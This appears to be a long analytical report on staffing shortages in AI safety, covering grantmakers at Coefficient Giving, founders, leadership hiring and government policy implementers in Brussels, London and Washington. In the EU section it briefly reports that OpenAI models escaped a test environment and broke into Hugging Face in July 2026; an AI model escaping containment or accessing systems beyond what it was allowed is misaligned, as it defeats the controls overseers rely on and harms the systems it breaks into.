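Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, tried to check the shortage by estimating the number of AI safety workers per grantmaker. Extrapolating from an earlier count gave about 1,400 full-time workers, and Abramovitch assumed 50 grantmakers, which is within Hazell's range. That makes 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations if a typical one has ten staff, which doesn't sound like too many. The real load should be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants.

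A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio should count everyone who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them, because grantmakers also bring people into the field. Others pointed out that grants to individuals take more time per person than grants to organisations.

Abramovitch was not persuaded, arguing that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must carry some information. If there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. And if good projects are scarcer than money, some grantmakers might do more good by leaving grantmaking to run one.

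The ratio is uncertain. With Hazell's low and high counts, it is about 47 or 23, and nobody knows what a healthy ratio would be. Still, it casts doubt on whether the existing organisations alone could keep 50 people busy, so the case for hiring many more depends heavily on the organisations that grantmakers might create.

### Faster decisions as an alternative

A foundation with too few assessors can also spend less time on each grant. Buhl, a commenter who had worked on incubating organisations, suspected that Coefficient Giving was short of staff because its grantmakers took so long to form detailed views of each grant, and asked why it didn't accept less rigour. Hazell replied in June that funders already seemed to be investigating less thoroughly than a year before.

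Coefficient Giving had sped up its grantmaking by September. It had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

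New hires can't explain much of that jump. The spring round closed on 24 May and rejections were still going out in late June, so few of its recruits could have been making grants by August. Larger grants and quicker approvals probably explain most of the increase. In September, Coefficient Giving highlighted three grants, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, that total almost $300 million. Redwood and Epoch were existing grantees with long records. This supports part of Alexander's objection, that Coefficient Giving could give strong teams much more money before it had many more grantmakers.

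Coefficient Giving still said in September that staff time was its main constraint. That can be true if the remaining work is slow. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the quicker grants are as good as the slower ones, and judging them may take years.

### Whether active grantmaking works

In a July comment, Aaron Scher asked under what conditions a foundation would not want more grantmakers, and set out four combinations of money and applicants.

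| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers matter for choosing among them, but a few may be enough | Existing staff can fund generously, though more staff could weed out harmful projects |
| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should raise money or do other work | More staff have little to assess unless they can create new applicants |

Scher thought the field was in the bottom right corner. If so, extra grantmakers help only to the extent that active grantmaking works, and Scher had not seen strong enough evidence to be confident that it does. Scher also saw some reason to expect active grantmaking to be hard, since most field-building is. Buhl worried, based on incubation work, that a vision is difficult to pass on and that anyone talented enough to carry it out is often already doing something just as good. A person able to do active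 grantmaking might achieve more by founding one organisation than by persuading other people to found two.

Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with active grantmaking so far and suggested it might get around the shortage of founders, because grantmakers who spend more time searching can find founders nobody in the field knows. Much of the team's success had come from people outside its immediate network. Muehlhauser didn't list the cases or say how many searches had failed. Hazell has acknowledged that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish, and advised anyone to whom this matters to ask grantmakers privately.

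Scher's argument matters most, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Its weak point is the assumption that strong applicants are few. Hazell described good proposals being turned away for lack of time, and Muehlhauser mentioned renewals waiting in a queue, so some ordinary assessment remained to be done in spring 2026. The faster process may have cleared part of it since then.

In September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, and it was still open to applicants in November. If Coefficient Giving later publishes how many organisations it produced, how much staff time they took and how they fared, outsiders will have better evidence than testimonials.

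### An extended deadline and 1,500 applicants

In its spring 2026 round, Coefficient Giving invited applications for ten or more grantmaker and senior generalist posts across five teams. By 13 May it had extended the deadline from 17 May to 24 May, which Muehlhauser attributed to "insufficient applications". In late June a rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient Giving said it had received more than 1,500 applications, or more than 150 per post if there were ten posts.

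The person who posted the email took it as proof that the shortage was imaginary. In May, before the figure was known, another commenter suspected that Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, but offered no evidence. There are more ordinary explanations. Coefficient Giving decided on the extension at least four days before the original deadline, while the 1,500 is a final count. Many people apply at the last minute, and Muehlhauser's post and the extra week presumably brought in more applications.

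The total also combines very different jobs. Besides general grantmakers, Coefficient Giving was looking for a China specialist fluent in Mandarin, an expert in AI information security, people with experience of US policy, two chiefs of staff, and biosecurity staff. More applications from generalists wouldn't help it fill the China post. For the general posts, it may have had plenty of applicants but too few who met its bar. Muehlhauser wrote that it routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned.

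Both statements can therefore be true, but "insufficient applications" was a misleading description to give job-seekers. Someone who read it would have expected much better odds than one in 150. The advertisement also strongly encouraged people to apply even if they doubted they were qualified. Alexander had stopped urging suitable friends to answer such appeals because thousands of capable people put in effort and then learn that the employer wanted someone else.

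Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people it hired, which would help to show how short of candidates it was. In its September update, it said it was "hiring aggressively" and still short of staff. Over the summer it advertised for recruiters and headhunters and for a new policy team in Washington. This suggests the hiring round didn't meet its needs, although a budget that nearly triples in a year would create new needs even after a successful round.

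### How much experience the job requires

Part of the confusion was about who Coefficient Giving wanted to hire. Earlier in the year, Alexander had asked Hazell why the many bright young people who want these jobs didn't solve the problem. Hazell answered that the shortage was of relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience, who could manage others and set strategy. Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers had to be senior, and objected that the job advertisements should state this.

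Both Muehlhauser and Hazell rejected that reading. Muehlhauser named four people, including Hazell, whom the team had hired as students or recent graduates, and wrote that all four had moved a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. A commenter later pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford, which makes them a doubtful guide to other graduates' chances. The team also chose whom to mention, and such a post would leave out any hires who struggled.

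As in research, grantmakers can only hire as many graduates as their experienced staff can supervise. Hazell suggested the problem may be worse in grantmaking because junior staff's work is harder to check. A manager can review a junior researcher's paper before anyone relies on it, but a busy manager can't easily check a judgement about a founder or a strategy without repeating much of the investigation, and a mistake can cost millions. Foundations are therefore slow to hand over authority. Hazell thought Coefficient Giving had probably also hired too slowly, which would affect the whole field because so much of the money passes through that one organisation.

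One commenter replied that a foundation short of managers should hire managers, which Coefficient Giving is trying to do. Its spring hiring round covered four levels of seniority, with starting pay from about $152,000 to $319,500, and in its September update it gave priority to finding experienced people who can set strategy and build programmes. But research organisations and policy groups want the same people, so each one who becomes a grantmaker is one fewer for other work. Smaller funders could ease the shortage somewhat by letting newcomers practise on small grants.

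In 2025 a critic of the major AI safety funders argued that the people they employed to judge political advocacy had hardly done any themselves. The critic also claimed that the funders' staff had built their careers almost entirely within effective altruism and that none had made grants at a traditional foundation.

An AI governance grantmaker who entered the job early in their career has defended hiring people with little experience. They argue that experienced advocates are often more useful if they stay in advocacy. Advocates from outside the field may not share its priorities, so it can be better to hire someone young who does and let them learn. The grantmaker also argues that people learn less from advocacy than one might think, because its results are slow and hard to trace, and advocates themselves disagree about what worked.

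The last of these arguments is the weakest. If advocates can't tell which campaigns succeeded, a grantmaker reading their reports can't tell any better. Experience also teaches things that don't depend on knowing why a law passed, such as how a congressional office works, which groups will join a coalition, and whether an applicant's timetable is realistic.

Coefficient Giving seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Its spring advertisement sought a political strategist who had run or funded advocacy campaigns. In July it put Caleb Watney in charge of US AI policy grants, most of which Muehlhauser's team had previously handled (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and worked at two others.

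Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, the advertisement for Watney's new team, asks for familiarity with AI policy in Washington and requires staff to work there in person. Candidates need depth in at least one of three areas: technical knowledge of AI, starting new policy organisations, and building coalitions. They don't all need to have worked in advocacy. The team could cover all three areas between its members, but only if Coefficient Giving finds people who have built coalitions and are willing to stop doing so to fund others who do.

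## Founders and heads of organisations

When a grantmaker finds a gap in the field, someone has to agree to lead the work on it. Existing organisations can sometimes take it on, but many can't grow quickly because they are short of supervisors. The other way for the field to grow is through new organisations, each of which needs a founder.

Existing organisations also need a new head when the old one leaves. This job differs from founding an organisation because the staff, funding and direction are already in place. Outsiders rarely notice when the search for a successor fails. A researcher may take over out of duty, and the post then looks filled even if they manage poorly. A few organisations have reportedly struggled for a long time to find a leader, but nobody has counted them.

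### Projects that funders want and nobody leads

Most activities that would help the world handle advanced AI have no significant project behind them, according to Muehlhauser (2025), in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. The main reason Muehlhauser gave was that Coefficient Giving and other funders received no promising applications for them. The examples included:

- policy development and advocacy in important countries that the field neglects
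- better model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's AI should behave
- software to detect and block attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in real use
- ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis
- a more robust system for reporting AI incidents
- technology for checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty

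Some of these projects already had people working on them, though on a smaller scale than Muehlhauser wanted. The post was a job advertisement for recruiters who would headhunt founders, so Muehlhauser had a reason to stress the gaps. Even so, the most direct evidence of a founder shortage is that a funder with money has described the projects it wants and can't find people to run them.

It doesn't show the cause, though. Capable people may not exist, may not have heard of the projects or may prefer the jobs they have. Muehlhauser's later success with founders from outside the team's network suggests that some suitable people were available but hard to find.

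Coefficient Giving has widened its search for founders. Alongside its public call, *Project Tailwind*, it has set up a talent scouts programme and offers a bounty for successful referrals. It warns in the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* that it may not answer every submission and may close the call if too many arrive. It evidently expects to hear from many would-be founders but to find few it would back.

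### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued that the field was wasting people it had already attracted. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and acknowledged being biased. Hobbhahn wrote that joining an existing organisation, helping it grow and learning from a mentor is normally smarter than starting one, but that AI safety was an exception because its organisations were rejecting so many people who could contribute.

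Hobbhahn guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based the guess on Apollo's own applications, rejections elsewhere and conversations with people who were hiring, but admitted that he had no solid method.

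Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if a new organisation failed. Many of its staff would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, and they could look for jobs at other safety organisations. The alternative at the time was often independent research on short grants, which few people with families or established careers would risk. Many people would join an organisation but not start one, so one person willing to commit could bring a team together.

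Critics replied that the field was short of good research agendas and of people to lead them, so new organisations would have little to do. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work. This would let juniors practise choosing projects, which they rarely get to do elsewhere. They would also make more mistakes, since a new group may have nobody experienced enough to tell them that a project is hopeless.

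In 2023, Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person to try an idea for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. Coefficient Giving now offers something very similar, $200,000 to $2 million over nine to 18 months. Funders still say they can't find enough founders, which suggests that money was only part of the problem in 2023. Hobbhahn also suspected that few people have both the skills to build an organisation and the technical ability to steer its research.

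### Whether the field undervalues founders

Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, blamed the field's culture. Kidd wanted AI safety to grow tenfold to a hundredfold in eight years, but reported that the number of researchers placed in the field was growing by only 25% a year. At that rate, that number would grow about sixfold in eight years. Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%.

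Kidd considered founders and training programmes the main constraints, but the growth figures can't show this, because a shortage of supervisors or cautious funders would slow growth in the same way. Kidd also accused grantmakers of sometimes deliberately holding back young organisations, and mentioned an influential 2022 memo that warned against diluting the field by growing too fast. Kidd called the post "a lot of hot takes" and declared a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder.

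One commenter with long experience of selecting grantees thought that growing the field was a weak reason to found an organisation. Anyone who just wants a larger field can join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people. The commenter did want more organisations, but only if their founders had good strategic judgement. A company that makes something useless loses its customers, but a nonprofit may keep its funding for years while it works on the wrong problem, so its founder has to notice the mistake without that signal.

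The commenter expected that young people encouraged to found "AI safety" organisations would mostly end up building training environments and selling them to AI companies, which would probably make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. This answers that prediction well, but doesn't show how many of the 150 do useful work.

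How severe the shortage looks depends on which view is right. If energy and organising ability are enough, the field could recruit founders from almost any industry. If founders must first develop their own view of AI risk, as the commenter believed, preferably by publishing it for others to criticise, there are far fewer candidates and each takes years to train. The commenter's position seems stronger for research and policy groups, where choosing the wrong problem can waste all the work that follows, than for an events team or a payroll service, whose users will soon complain if the service is poor.

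### New organisations or larger ones

Some projects may not need a founder. Coefficient Giving advises would-be founders to talk first to people already working on the problem, because an existing organisation may have the expertise, reputation or scarce resources that the project needs. It also invites pitches for new teams inside existing organisations, and the ideas in its *Build something important* are open to existing teams as well as new ones. When a team inside an existing organisation takes on a project, it needs a team leader rather than a founder, and that person doesn't have to raise money or set up a legal entity.

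Coefficient Giving's recent grants support both new and existing organisations. It funded Resolution, a new organisation, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity.

Whether a new organisation adds supervision capacity depends partly on its founder's previous job. For example, if a research lead who supervises four juniors leaves to start an organisation and spends half the week on fundraising and hiring, they can supervise only two, and the field loses two places until the new organisation finds another lead. If the founder instead comes from a job at an AI company with no juniors to supervise, the field gains two places at once. Coefficient Giving is especially keen for staff at the leading AI companies to start their own projects, and this added capacity may be one of the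 benefits.

Expanding an existing organisation works badly where a project needs independence. An organisation that relies on AI companies for contracts or access would find it hard to publish a credible scorecard of those companies. Expansion also can't help with ideas that the heads of existing organisations think are mistaken. Nobody has compared what the same people and money achieve in a new organisation and in an expanded one, so there is no proof that the field mainly needs to expand existing organisations, or that it needs more founders.

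### Status, credibility and risk

In most industries, people compete to run organisations. Kidd argues that AI safety researchers often get more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders do, so a talented person has little reason to take on a founder's worries. As evidence, Kidd points out that many successful founders work in research-heavy roles, among them Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Beth Barnes of METR. But research experience may also make people better founders, which would explain the same pattern. Kidd gives no pay figures. Coefficient Giving tells founders to budget for competitive salaries and describes pay as "usually a solvable problem", so pay may deter fewer people now than it once did.

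These incentives matter most to people who could either do research or lead an organisation. An operations manager who becomes head of an organisation will usually earn more. But the field mostly trains researchers, so many of its potential leaders would have to give up research to lead.

Credibility may be a bigger obstacle. A new organisation has no results, so funders have to judge the founder's record. People usually build a record in AI safety through research fellowships, which select largely for research skill. Someone who is excellent at hiring and negotiating may therefore never build a record that funders notice. Still, MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started AI safety organisations, though there is no comparable figure for the people whom fellowships filter out.

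Founding is also risky, and diversifying funding doesn't remove all of the risk. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and much of the rest comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies' valuations or revenue are to fall by something like 80% within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the probability at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Claude's estimate is very rough, but a crash could lead several funders to cut back at the same time. Hobbhahn's reassurance that staff can move to another organisation if theirs fails would then be much less reliable, because many organisations could fail at once.

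Kidd adds that people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, while people who start companies tend to be the opposite. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Some caution is useful in a founder because a failed safety project can leave the world worse off, whereas investors in an ordinary start-up can lose only what they put in. Open Philanthropy gave a large grant to OpenAI in its early days, and OpenAI later became one of the companies racing to build the most powerful AI.

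### What funders want from a founder

Coefficient Giving wants founders who are ambitious, move quickly, concentrate on what matters most and can build an excellent team. They must explain how their project would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and then work for years with little evidence of whether it is succeeding. Revenue is a poor guide even for a for-profit organisation, and a catastrophe that didn't happen is nearly impossible to measure. Experts can't tell founders whether a project is working either, because they disagree about basic assumptions. Founders also have to do the ordinary work of a start-up, such as hiring, fundraising and managing.

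A good employee can succeed without many of these abilities. Someone else has chosen the problem and raised the money for the salary, and a manager will probably notice if the work goes off course. A brilliant researcher who dislikes hiring people is still a valuable employee, but to found an organisation they would need a partner who enjoys hiring.

Coefficient Giving's stated criteria extend beyond the usual research background. It is particularly interested in people with any one of seven strengths. Four are technical: general technical ability, experience of building complex or security-critical systems, deep research expertise, and experience of auditing systems or attacking them to find weaknesses. The other three are having founded or scaled something, communicating exceptionally well, and having a record of spotting talent. An experienced manager from outside AI could therefore meet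 the stated criteria. Until Coefficient Giving publishes whom it has funded, outsiders can't tell how often such applicants succeed.

It advises people not to found an organisation unless they are ready to give the work considerable time over several years. Its smallest grants let a person test an idea before setting up a legal entity. Those who make good progress can apply after about three months for the next level of grant, which provides $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. The largest grants, from $20 million to more than $200 million, are for exceptional founding teams and for organisations with strong records.

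### What leadership vacancies ask for

Judging by their titles, 349 of the 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board were for heads of organisations or other senior staff. These titles contained words such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder", excluding those for assistants. The 349 postings came from 142 organisations.

| Skill tag | Leadership postings | All postings |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% | 14% |
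| Operations | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Policy | 33.8% | 24.4% |
| Strategy | 27.2% | 12.2% (after 1 June 2024 only) |
| Research | 8.6% | 43% |
| Information security | 6% | 18.7% |
| Software engineering | 2.9% | 20.7% |

The old shared tag makes the operations figures somewhat too high and probably makes the leadership figure for strategy too low. The most common pairing was management with operations, which appeared in 20.9% of leadership postings.

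Fewer than one leadership posting in ten has a research tag, but more leaders than that may need to understand research. The tags cover only the main skills for each job, and those in the table average fewer than two per leadership posting. The director of a research group has to manage people and judge the quality of their work, but the posting may carry only the management tag. The leadership titles also cover very different jobs. They include head of finance but not "research lead", a title some senior scientists hold.

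Founders hardly appear in these data because most of them create their own jobs. The figures better describe the senior jobs that organisations advertise. Management experience is the most common requirement for those jobs, which is a reason to look for candidates well beyond the field's best researchers.

### How many organisations start and survive

Nobody publishes a reliable record of AI safety organisations that have opened and closed. An informal estimate from spring 2026 was that at most a few dozen start each year, fewer survive, and perhaps only a handful achieve much. Kidd's figure of about 150 organisations can't be turned into a survival rate, because there would be 150 if 25 had started each year for six years and all had survived, or if 25 had started each year for 12 years and half had closed.

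Survival is also an imperfect measure of success. Redwood had tried to grow fairly quickly and was shrinking again when Hobbhahn wrote in 2023. Some people took this as a reason for funders to be more careful, but Hobbhahn thought Redwood had been worth funding for its research and the people it trained. Three years later, Redwood was one of the organisations Coefficient Giving most wanted to expand.

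At least one new programme for would-be founders filled its places easily. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes recruiting for the two-week programme in San Francisco. The organisers received five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. Within days they had filled 30 places and were turning away people they considered top talent. The organisers have an interest in praising their participants, and two weeks is a small commitment compared with the years a founder must give. But if their assessment is even roughly right, some of the people funders are looking for may already want to start an organisation but lack a partner, an idea or an introduction.

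## Policy implementation: people who can carry proposals through government

Some projects that funders want founders to start would achieve little without government help. For example, a founder can build a good system for reporting AI incidents, but companies may ignore it unless a law or regulator requires them to use it.

Policy researchers work out what a government should do. They might compare incident reporting in aviation and medicine and conclude that AI developers should report serious failures within days. Implementers then decide which companies the duty covers, find a bill that could include it, win the votes, give an agency the power to require reports, and staff it with people who can understand them. Implementers work in legislators' offices, ministries, agencies and standards bodies, and in the advocacy groups and companies that deal with them. John Teichman of MATS Research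 described demand for people who know how organisations work, have a grounding in AI safety and can "effectuate" high-level ideas in government.

### From proposal to enforcement in the EU

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, show how many skills this work takes. They began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

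The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use, so it had no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the European Parliament and member governments were still working on the bill, and Parliament's version of June 2023 included duties for the models themselves. People who wanted such rules had to know that the bill could still be amended to include them, who was writing the amendments, and when it would be too late to change the text.

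Drafters then had to turn "the most dangerous models" into a test that officials and courts could apply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it lets the Commission change the threshold. The drafters needed technical knowledge to choose this measure and legal skill to make it adjustable. They also exempted most testing before a model's release. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), this exemption made it unclear whether the Commission could act when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

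During negotiations over the Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models and preferred codes of conduct. The deal reached that December kept binding duties but let companies show compliance by following a code of practice. Negotiators had to judge which concessions would leave the main duties intact.

The Act doesn't explain in detail how a company should assess a risk, so independent experts wrote the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. The experts had to understand how companies train and test models, and to write commitments that most companies would accept. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In February 2026, the Commission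 missed its deadline for guidance on a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, and companies had to prepare without it, according to *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (Mondaq, 2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself (Mondaq,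 *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). This work needs lawyers, investigators and engineers. The Commission has also appointed 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement for two years (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), so it can draw on some expertise without hiring for it.

Few people could do all of these jobs. A skilled negotiator may be unable to evaluate a model, for example. Candidates therefore learn little from an appeal for "policy people", and an employer can be short of one kind of implementer while turning away another.

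### What strong technical candidates don't know

Employers hiring for governance roles told MATS in late 2025 that the main gap was in candidates with both substantive policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulatory mechanisms are available or how governments make policy.

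Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and can't easily write it down. MATS Research gave political timing, building relationships across party lines and getting things through a bureaucracy as examples. Employers also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts, accept partial wins and keep going through frustrating processes. They thought these social skills separated successful candidates from those who struggled despite strong analysis.

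Only a minority of the 23 interviews concerned governance, and MATS didn't publish how many, so the findings may reflect the views of a handful of employers. The findings also mix knowledge that is easy to acquire with knowledge that isn't. A capable engineer could learn the structure of Congress from a textbook in a few weeks, but would probably take much longer to learn when a committee is open to persuasion.

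A 2026 funding dispute illustrates the harder kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government unit that tests advanced AI models, had an appropriation of $10 million that year. In June, the House science committee considered a bill to write the centre into law. According to two people familiar with the discussions, cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some members wanted to authorise much more money, but a procedural rule barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling of $20 million set by the House Committee on Appropriations. Because of that rule, even proof that the centre needed $100 million might not have affected the meeting.

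Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, gave a different explanation in public. He offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because, he said, it wasn't possible to know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Both explanations may be true, but someone who heard only Obernolte's would not have learned about the ceiling. An experienced committee aide would probably have checked the ceiling before drafting the amendment.

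MATS recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or industry bodies, which it considered far more useful than policy projects done in isolation. The recommendation follows from the claim about tacit knowledge, but MATS reported no comparison of how trainees fared under the two approaches.

### Who can take a government job

Citizenship rules exclude many candidates regardless of skill. CAISI, which in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), employs only US citizens. Staff must work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to *Careers at CAISSI*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre. The EU AI Office hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in autumn 2025 that many European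 AI experts had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. These hiring rules may help explain why employers told 80,000 Hours that European citizens with AI context were among the hardest people to hire.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is more open, at least for technical jobs. It can hire people of almost any nationality for these and sponsor their visas, according to AISI's *Careers*. Candidates for policy and other non-technical jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. This makes it harder for AISI to recruit Americans for policy jobs than for technical ones.

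Security clearance further limits who can be hired. AISI warns that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but the institute strongly preferred candidates who were eligible for a counter-terrorist check in a 2026 advertisement, *Expression of Interest*. A foreign specialist could get a visa and still have to wait years to become eligible for some posts.

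Government applications also have their own formalities. In December 2025, the US centre advertised for an AI research scientist under the official title "IT Specialist". Candidates had 25 days to apply through the federal jobs website. Assessors would read only the first two pages of a résumé and give no credit for experience listed without dates and hours worked. The centre also had a form for expressing interest in working there, but submitting it didn't count as an application (NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*). A researcher who sent a long academic CV could fail on paperwork alone. Some other government posts require a particular degree, such as law or public policy.

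Pay deters engineers more than policy specialists. The American post paid $120,579 to $195,200, and recent AI Office posts paid $55,000 to $120,000, taxed lightly, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. An Irish member of the European Parliament told Transformer that the EU salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. Britain adds a special allowance to technical salaries. A 2025 advertisement, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, offered up to £145,000, including an allowance of £76,230. Lawyers and policy specialists usually give up less by joining a government, but some have better-paid options within AI safety, such as grantmaking.

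Slow hiring makes this worse. The AI Office takes several months to hire, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In the United States, rules for many federal posts require rigid ranking of candidates and interview quotas, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank closely aligned with President Trump. The institute's complaint is part of a wider attack on civil service protections. It acknowledges that the rules were meant to prevent favouritism, which is a reason to be cautious about scrapping them.

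### Staffing in Brussels, London and Washington

The AI Office has money for more staff than it has managed to recruit. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 people and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 by July 2026, so seven months after the deadline it was probably still about 15 short of its target. Departures may account for part of the gap. In August, *EU blir världens AI-polis* in Dagens PS reported that recruitment was still slow, largely because of rigid pay scales.

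The office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued earlier that the two units needed at least 200 people in total. The Commission wants 38 more staff for enforcement. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described this expansion as already under way, but Soares reported that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

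AISI grew much faster. By August 2025, two years after its launch, it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which may count only technical staff. Besides its allowance and looser nationality rules, AISI started with about twice the AI Office's funding and avoided much of the usual bureaucracy. It also had no law to enforce, so it could concentrate on testing models. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its careers page listed no open technical roles in November, though the new money may change that. AISI also has to compete with nonprofits for senior people. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, for example, now leads the research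 organisation Resolution.

In Washington, a lack of openings is a more immediate problem than finding good candidates. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to work with the centre in December 2025, but by 30 September 2026 none of the centre's six teams was hiring. The White House had removed one director after four days in the job, and the next resigned within months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its $10 million budget was about an eighth of AISI's. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

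Even a skilled evaluator can't join the centre until it resumes hiring, and can't make AI companies follow its advice, because its agreements with them are voluntary. People who could get it a bigger budget and a legal mandate through Congress might help with both problems. Recruitment could then become the main difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and wanted the centre to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

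### What public-sector vacancies ask for

On the 80,000 Hours job board, 386 of the AI safety and security postings came from public institutions, mostly in the United States and Britain. Policy was a main skill in 54.9% of them and research in 48.2%. However, AISI posted 215 of the 386 and asked for a different mix of skills from the other institutions.

| Skill tag | All public postings (386) | AISI (215) | Other public bodies (171) |
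|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 54.9% | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| Research | 48.2% | 54.4% | 40.4% |
| Software engineering | 23.6% | 33% | 11.7% |
| Research and policy together | 17.1% | 12.6% | 22.8% |

Outside AISI, three-quarters of the postings call for policy skills and few call for software engineering. About 70% of the policy postings at these other bodies had no research tag. This share is the closest measure in the data of demand for implementation, but it is rough because "policy" can cover anything from drafting regulations to writing briefings.

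### How much government experience is worth

Employers who spoke to MATS wanted people who had worked in government. Some employers in the 80,000 Hours survey thought a course or fellowship gave enough context to someone with one to three years of relevant experience. These views may be compatible, because the survey answers were about understanding AI safety and covered non-research jobs in general, whereas MATS's interviewees were talking about understanding government. A candidate with three years in a ministry and a good course on AI risk might satisfy both groups.

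Technical jobs in government seem to require less of this experience. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who joined AISI after Harvard, was 25 when he was leading the team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. His team needs to know how models fail, and colleagues with civil service experience can deal with ministers.

People who implement policy get quick feedback on many small questions. A drafter soon learns whether a committee's lawyers will accept an amendment, and an investigator learns by the deadline whether a request for information has produced a usable reply. Experience should therefore make people better at getting a measure adopted and enforced, even if it doesn't make them much better at choosing which measure to pursue. The AI governance grantmaker who defended hiring newcomers doubted that policy work teaches much, because its feedback is so weak. That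 is a fair point about whether a law makes a catastrophe less likely, since nobody can yet tell how much safer the EU's code has made any model.

An employer that has already chosen a policy could reasonably hire a former official who knows little about AI and teach them the rest, but one still choosing between policies has more reason to require knowledge of AI from the start.

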